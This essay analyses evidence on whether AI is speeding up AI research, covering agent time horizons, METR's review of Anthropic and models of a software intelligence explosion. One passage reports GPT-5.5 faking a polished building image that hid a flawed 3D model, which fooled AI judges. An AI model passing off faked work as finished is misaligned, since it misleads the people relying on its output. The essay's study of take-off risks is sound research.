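Perplexity tracks progress in pre-training without using test tasks. It measures how poorly a model predicts the next token of a text, on average, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began to produce what he calls groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms,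 as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

Most of the recent improvement in perplexity came in 2026. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time, METR's time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Perplexity therefore misses most of what reasoning models added, as Pachocki acknowledges. Its steep improvement since GPT-5.2 suggests that progress in pre-training has sped up too. However, OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

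### Results from everyday research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures its agents' success in ordinary work. An AI classifier reviews sessions in which staff gave tasks to coding agents, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excludes sessions with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. More than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

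In November, OpenAI published an update on how often agents succeed on their own. The first two rows of the table show figures from that update. The last two give rough estimates of the time horizons those figures imply, using the kind of curve METR uses and assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
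| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Implied 50 percent time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on benchmarks, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80 percent figures are less certain than the 50 percent figures because they describe tasks far shorter than those in the data.

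In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam also estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80 percent success, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. He estimates about nine minutes for Google, which has published a similar chart for a single period. He compares these with the horizons expected from the models' ECI scores and METR's trend, which are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). The scenario in *AI 2027* implied a horizon more than 100 times as long as the real ones.

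*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name, reaches a similarly modest conclusion about the company's own research, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration." Google says AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

The gap may be smaller than Naam's multiples suggest. METR timed people who were generally skilled at programming, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates refer to such experts, a gap of 33 or 41 times could shrink to three or four times. With horizons doubling every four months, AI would close that smaller gap in seven or eight months. Even the full 33-fold gap would take only about five doublings, or 20 months, to close.

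Naam's argument about growth is harder to answer. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, so the gap is widening. If that continues, AI's performance in real research will lag the forecasts by a growing delay rather than a fixed one.

### Why real work looks harder

Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score. METR once rated its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, but it had no tasks from the upper half of the scale. Its tasks also involve no cooperation with other people or agents, and they rarely limit resources or penalise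 mistakes.

Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve when it can check its own answers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind tested its Aletheia system on 700 open problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 137 of the 200 answers that reviewers could clearly assess were wrong, and only 6.5 percent were useful. Ten months later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch corrected many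 of the problems during that period.

Like Christiano, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries could happen in machine learning, perhaps as soon as 2027, even though the field relies more on experiments. His reason is that its researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

But ease of checking can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs, 35 percent of requests to launch them, and 25 percent of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. They also succeeded on 69 percent of communication tasks and 58 percent of analysis tasks, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports. If ease of checking were the only factor, agents should do better at code than at communication. Writing code for a complex existing system may require more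 knowledge of how the parts fit together, and the communication tasks may have been shorter.

The classifier may also be too lenient on work that is hard to check. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work. When the researchers tried AI judges instead, the measured success rate for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture of a building, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover that it was flawed. OpenAI's classifier deals mostly with computing tasks, where failures may be easier to spot in the session records, but its success rates could still be too high.

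The human evaluators also found rapid improvement. AI completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard when the index began and 16.1 percent eight months later, so it is getting better at messy work too, from a low base. But much of the rise comes from one unusually strong release, which scored about twice as high as any earlier model.

OpenAI's figures may also understate its agents' progress if staff delegate harder tasks as the models improve, since a task that takes a person three hours can be routine or obscure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the opposite concern, that part of the measured improvement may come from a change in what researchers delegate. The growth in two uses between January and August gives this concern some support. Monitoring training runs and technical help were among the uses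 that grew most, and agents succeed at monitoring 79 percent of the time and, according to iXBT, at answering technical questions 72 percent of the time. But OpenAI also says that staff delegate longer and higher-level tasks than before, so changes in delegation could make the measured improvement either too high or too low.

An 80 percent success rate may be an unfair standard for live work. If a tenth of requests are impossible because someone described them badly or a tool was broken, an agent has to complete 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Naam tries to correct for this and says his main conclusions still hold. OpenAI's researchers also value the agents highly at their present success rates. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median respondent chose 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent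 of its computing power. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that agents can help a lot before they are reliable. Reliability matters more when nobody is there to catch their mistakes, as in the fully automated research that a software-driven take-off would require.

### Tests closer to research

Some researchers have built tests that leave more of the method to the AI. The Princeton-led project comes closest to ordinary research, because it gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. AI as Normal Technology calls such tests "shadow evaluations", because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers but can't find their answer online. After the reviewers rejected both papers, the team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs.

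Some of the failures had little to do with creativity. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for an AI review and how long the paper could be. Better training might fix those faults fairly quickly. The agents also tended to give up promising ideas after a poor test, which is a failure of research judgement and probably harder to fix. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports that the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and that a further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

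METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people would achieve the same gain on an open-ended task, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. Below that budget, AI achieves more for the money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further 1 percent speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that failed.

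In METR's test, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, while METR estimates that people would have achieved roughly 4 percent for the same money. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Mythos Preview achieved a much larger, 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test, but that test starts with inefficient code, while METR's starts with code that many people have already improved. AI research at a leading company probably involves both kinds of work, and how much AI speeds it up depends heavily on the share of each.

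The speedrun is a single project, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. METR has kept working on more realistic benchmarks, and Naam mentions that it published a new report on the problem the same day as his essay.

### What would settle the question

An outside group could draw tasks at random from the research of several AI companies, including tasks that staff would not normally give to an agent. The group would time experts on these tasks, then give the same tasks to each new model with the same budget and no human help. Reviewers who did not know whether a person or an AI had done the work would judge the results.

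A random sample would include work that is hard to check, and a fixed set of tasks would keep changes in delegation from affecting the trend. The group would need to report the 80 and 95 percent horizons as well as the 50 percent one. If the 80 percent horizon on these tasks doubled every four or five months, AI in real research would be about two years behind the benchmark trend. If it stayed near 15 minutes while benchmark scores kept rising, forecasters would have little reason to use those scores to predict when AI research will be automated.

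## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR's central estimates imply that the company's overall progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind that figure, and neither OpenAI nor Google has reported an effect of that size.

### What METR examined

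METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of algorithmic improvements, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In passages that thezvi quotes, METR says the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

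METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

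KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration. Anthropic had competing incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors, but fast progress also brought the company closer to a threshold in its safety policy that calls for stronger precautions.

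### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company can also calculate for its unreleased models. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The earlier trend was therefore about

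29 / 1.9 ≈ 15 points a year

At that pace Anthropic would have needed almost two years to make the progress it made in one. Based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The result depends heavily on a few unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card (safety report) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

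From the public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise rose at their old pace. The internal models rule that out. But dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and this matched the data quite well too. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope could continue, while the jump may have come from a larger model. Todd infers from Mythos Preview's price that it may have been about five times as large as its predecessor, and a company can't keep making its models five times larger every few months. With so few models since October 2025, neither pattern is much more convincing than the other.

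METR's estimate also depends on the method. It ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the Anthropic-only figure may be the better guide.

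Anthropic's growth during the starting period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been abnormally slow, for reasons that METR lists. Todd had pointed out in the spring that Anthropic was behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. A company that is catching up can copy what has worked elsewhere, so it can improve quickly for a while without any help from AI.

The AECI also favours tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved most, so METR thinks the AECI may overstate the acceleration. METR also gives two reasons why it may understate it. Some of Anthropic's growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. METR's staff still disagree about how to weigh this evidence.

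### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

An acceleration in AI progress doesn't show what caused it. METR considered an acceleration surprising because AI improvements normally become harder to find and depend on growing amounts of compute. Some input would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace of progress. Training compute kept growing, but METR is confident that it did not grow faster than before.

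Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted a year. The remaining candidate is Anthropic's use of its own models, which METR guesses accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

This is partly an argument by elimination, so it depends on how complete the list of alternatives is, and most of the reasoning isn't public. The timing also counts against it, because scores began to rise faster around October 2025, well before Claude was leading much of Anthropic's research. METR answers that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. That is plausible, but it means AI became the main cause at about the time the others faded. If the other causes have lasted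 longer than METR thinks, AI's true share is lower.

The interviews give more direct support. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much". As he understood it, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

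The often-quoted figure of 1.7 combines METR's two estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80 percent of it:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Both inputs are uncertain, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Total acceleration | If AI accounts for half | If AI accounts for 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
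| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The table compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a company that uses no AI. Anthropic's engineers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so AI's full effect on the pace of research may be slightly larger than the table suggests.

Lifland and colleagues compared the 1.7 with the *AI 2027* scenario, which gives a month-by-month path for how much AI speeds up AI progress. By their calculation, the scenario reaches 1.7 around the spring of 2027, about five months later than Anthropic did. The group then moved its forecasts for automated AI research into 2027. But the five-month lead applies only to this measure. At least at OpenAI, AI is far behind the scenario in the length of real research tasks it can complete reliably. Also, if total acceleration were 1.4 instead of 1.9, the AI-driven figure would fall to about 1.3.

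Anthropic could measure the effect of AI more directly by giving its newest model to some randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others and comparing what each group contributes to the next model. The comparison would be imperfect because teams share their results, and delaying access for some teams would somewhat slow a company that is competing with other developers. It would still be much better evidence than an estimate that credits AI with whatever other causes don't explain.

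METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments, but its view changed several times as new information arrived, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the details. Even without bottlenecks, the acceleration may not become self-reinforcing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports becoming much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

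### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles how fast AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. Its statements about how close it is to the threshold have changed quickly.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated that it was still less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements in the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate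 was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private version.

The public estimate therefore accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers could easily have taken it to mean something well below 2. METR reached a similar view in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main report, and said the public document "overall understates" the acceleration. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

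Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's share prospectus. Anthropic warned in one version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then announced in an amendment filed on 10 November that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded that this model alone did not meet the threshold.

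| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic gave the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August | Private risk report | Just under 2, possibly more |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
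| 10 November | Amended prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

The rows don't all describe the same thing. The 1.7 in the Haiku card is an acceleration from all causes, so it is comparable to METR's 1.9 and not to the 1.7 that AI Futures attributes to AI, which is the same number by coincidence. The 10 November announcement rests partly on a forecast, so it reflects what Anthropic expects but adds little evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of the company's research. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's.

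### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it sorted research tasks into levels of automation, from work that people do alone to work that Claude does alone. The share of work led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for some caution.

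The share of work that AI leads is a different quantity from the speed of research. Suppose each task takes a researcher the same amount of time, and the 26 percent that Claude leads suddenly takes people no time at all. Researchers could then do

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as much. The actual gain could be smaller, since people still have to supervise Claude, or larger, since Claude helps with most of the remaining tasks and may do some that nobody had time for before. The index is therefore compatible with METR's estimate but doesn't confirm it.

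It is also a shaky basis for forecasts. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Todd extends the trend to Claude leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August reaches 90 percent around the end of 2027. Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points reaches 90 percent in February 2027. Both dates could be too early, because the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

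### Why staff estimates mislead

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's best unreleased model in October said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company.

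The standard warning about such reports comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. With AI they took 19 percent longer. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Their estimates were therefore off by a factor of

1.19 / 0.80 ≈ 1.5

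The forum writer wunan cited this trial as an objection when Anthropic reported in an earlier system card that its heaviest users of AI saw a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The objection was reasonable then, but it is weaker against a reported uplift of 12, because an error of the same size would still leave an uplift of 8. Nobody knows whether the error would be the same size, and the tools in the trial are long out of date. The trial shows that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but it can't be used to correct a figure from late 2026.

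METR (2026) has since collected data on software developers, which produced the estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo used. METR thinks these estimates are too low, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so the study probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from it. Randomised trials of this kind are becoming harder to run.

METR (2026) had already criticised an official Anthropic survey, used in February 2026 to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic used that survey to show that AI's effect was small, and people now use the company's polls to show that it is large, but poor surveys are weak evidence for either conclusion.

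Even accurate answers would need careful interpretation. Someone asked how much faster they work may think of the tasks they give to AI and forget the meetings, waiting and decisions that AI doesn't speed up. Under a stricter test proposed by Redwood Research, a fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A Redwood writer discussing Claude Mythos Preview in the spring thought an uplift that large was very unlikely.

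By Redwood's rough conversion, such an uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. If METR is right about Anthropic, something that looked very unlikely in April had happened by October. The conversion can also be used to check the figure of 12. If the same relation holds for larger uplifts, which is a strong assumption, progress would be about 2.7 times as fast. That is well above METR's central estimate but still within the range METR would not find surprising.

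Records of output don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa argues that the increase still implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, as long as each line is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

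A simple model illustrates both his argument and its weakness. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is half the work, 8 times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But if AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, the true increase in code is fourfold, and research output only doubles. If coding is also only a third of the work, research output rises to about 1.6 times its original level.

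### OpenAI and Google

METR has published no comparable assessment of another company. Anthropic's rivals report less acceleration in their own assessments. OpenAI found a small acceleration on its own version of the capabilities index, and Google found no significant acceleration in its research as a whole.

This makes it harder to argue that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily and value it highly, so if heavy use were enough to make progress 1.7 times as fast, OpenAI should see a similar speedup. Claude may be more useful for research than OpenAI's models, or Anthropic may use AI better. But Anthropic may also have been catching up, as Todd suggested, in which case AI would account for less of its acceleration. The companies calculate their indices differently, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

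OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November. In the 2025 version of its safety rules, the company defined that level as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This standard is about how much AI helps the staff, rather than how fast capabilities improve, which is the basis of Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI could therefore reach "High" while its overall progress sped up only a little. The next level, "Critical", is closer to a test of the company's pace. One way to reach it was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months.

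Outsiders can test the models that companies release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) did this for METR two weeks after the Anthropic report, and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But these tests can't show how quickly a company is developing its next models. Outsiders need internal records for that, and each company has shared different ones. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at everyday research. Anthropic has not released equally detailed data, so Naam leaves it almost entirely out of his comparison of forecasts with real work. Anthropic did, however, let METR compare the progress of its unreleased models with its past progress. If Anthropic published its agents' success rates and OpenAI allowed a review like METR's,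 it would be much easier to tell whether AI is speeding up research in general or 2026 was an unusual year at one company.

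## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

METR estimates that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. A speed-up of that size could happen without setting off a runaway, which requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. For that, each improvement in software has to add enough research capacity to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. Economists describe these two opposing effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general.

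### The returns condition

Let S be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort converts into progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers make progress only about three quarters as fast after each doubling of S.

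With human researchers, R does not rise just because the software has improved, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

The loop accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if it is smaller. If the two are equal, growth is exponential.

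Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. With the values swapped, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Improvement in software | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
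| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 1,024-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About 1 million-fold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

These values of λ and β are only illustrations, but they show that a small difference can greatly change the outcome. S becomes infinite after 7.7 years in the first column, while in the last column software keeps improving indefinitely, but more and more slowly.

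In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to make itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns

The condition depends only on the ratio λ/β, so we don't have to measure λ and β separately. If software has improved and research effort has grown, both at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the rising difficulty. λ/β then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers call this ratio the returns to research, and the loop accelerates if it is above 1.

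Bloom and colleagues put the ratio at about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and Erdil and Besiroglu used that figure. The ratio seems to be much higher for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has tripled each year and that research effort has also roughly tripled, which puts the ratio at 1, exactly on the border. But they list several estimates of software progress, and the ratio depends heavily on which one is used. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that keeps their assumption about effort.

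| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of model development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of model development, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If total effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, returns would be about 1.6.

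Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the equation, this means β is above zero. A positive β makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule one out, because λ could still be larger than β.

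All these estimates describe years in which computing power was growing fast, but a software runaway would have to happen without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they have outpaced the computing power available for training, and capability stalls until the company gets more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find other algorithms that don't depend on scale as much.

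The value of λ could also differ for AI workers. A hundred times as many agents would make progress about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.6, but only 2.5 times as fast if it is 0.2. Naam argues that studies predicting an explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found. If extra agents helped research as a whole as little as they helped in the experiments he cites, the loop would eventually fade for any β above zero.

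Instead of running more agents, a company could use better software to run each agent faster, which would avoid much of the duplication. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, estimates that AI already works at about ten times human speed and that an automated researcher working nights and weekends would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

### When people still do part of the work

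The condition assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose people still have to do the part that used to take a tenth of the time, while AI does the other nine tenths s times as fast. A project that took one year now takes 0.1 + 0.9/s years, so research goes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times as fast. That is 5.3 times when s is 10 and 9.2 times when s is 100. It can never be more than 10 times, even if AI does its share instantly. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law.

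The remaining tenth also weakens the loop long before research gets near the limit. Suppose that, in the favourable case from before, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, AI starts at human speed and gets faster in proportion to S. When AI is 4.5 times as fast as people at its share of the work, research as a whole is 3.3 times as fast. Software is then improving only about 13 percent faster than at the start, and its growth slows from there because better software no longer adds enough effort to offset the rising difficulty.

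A company with a lot of computing power might instead begin with a jump in research effort. If AI did its nine tenths of the work almost instantly from the first day, effort would rise tenfold and progress would be about four times as fast. Effort would then stay at that level while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow to its original pace by the time software had improved about 32-fold. Outsiders who saw only the first months could easily mistake this for the start of runaway progress.

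Bottlenecks can also lie in the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that training a model requires two processes and that AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount of computing power, then even cutting the first one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

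It is hard to tell how strict such bottlenecks are in practice. One commenter on Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift considered a case where coding is half of the job and the other half can't be sped up or skipped. Researchers would then never write more than twice as much useful code, because they would have no use for any more. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code. So either the rest of the job took up much less than half of their time, or they could partly replace it with code, or much of the new code was of little value. Another comment describes how the last might happen at a software company, where faster coding lets staff test more product ideas, but they come up with good ones about as often as before.

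The human share could also keep shrinking. If AI learned to do half of the remaining tenth, the limit would rise from 10 times to 20, and if only a hundredth were left, it would rise to 100. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. A forecaster who expects AI to do 90 percent of AI research next year therefore still needs to know how long AI will take to learn the other 10 percent.

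### The time needed for each round

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* recounts that people used to discuss whether a take-off could happen literally overnight. Few now find that plausible, because experiments and training runs take time even in a fully automated laboratory, but a take-off could still unfold over months.

If every new generation needs a three-month training run, a company can produce at most four generations a year. Better software can shorten the run, but the more a company uses an efficiency gain to save time, the less it can use that gain to improve the model. For example, a company that doubles the efficiency of training can train the same model in six weeks, or use the full three months to train a better one.

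Ord describes feedback loops of very different lengths. Replacing today's method of printing chips would take decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds and without a new model. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model improves too.

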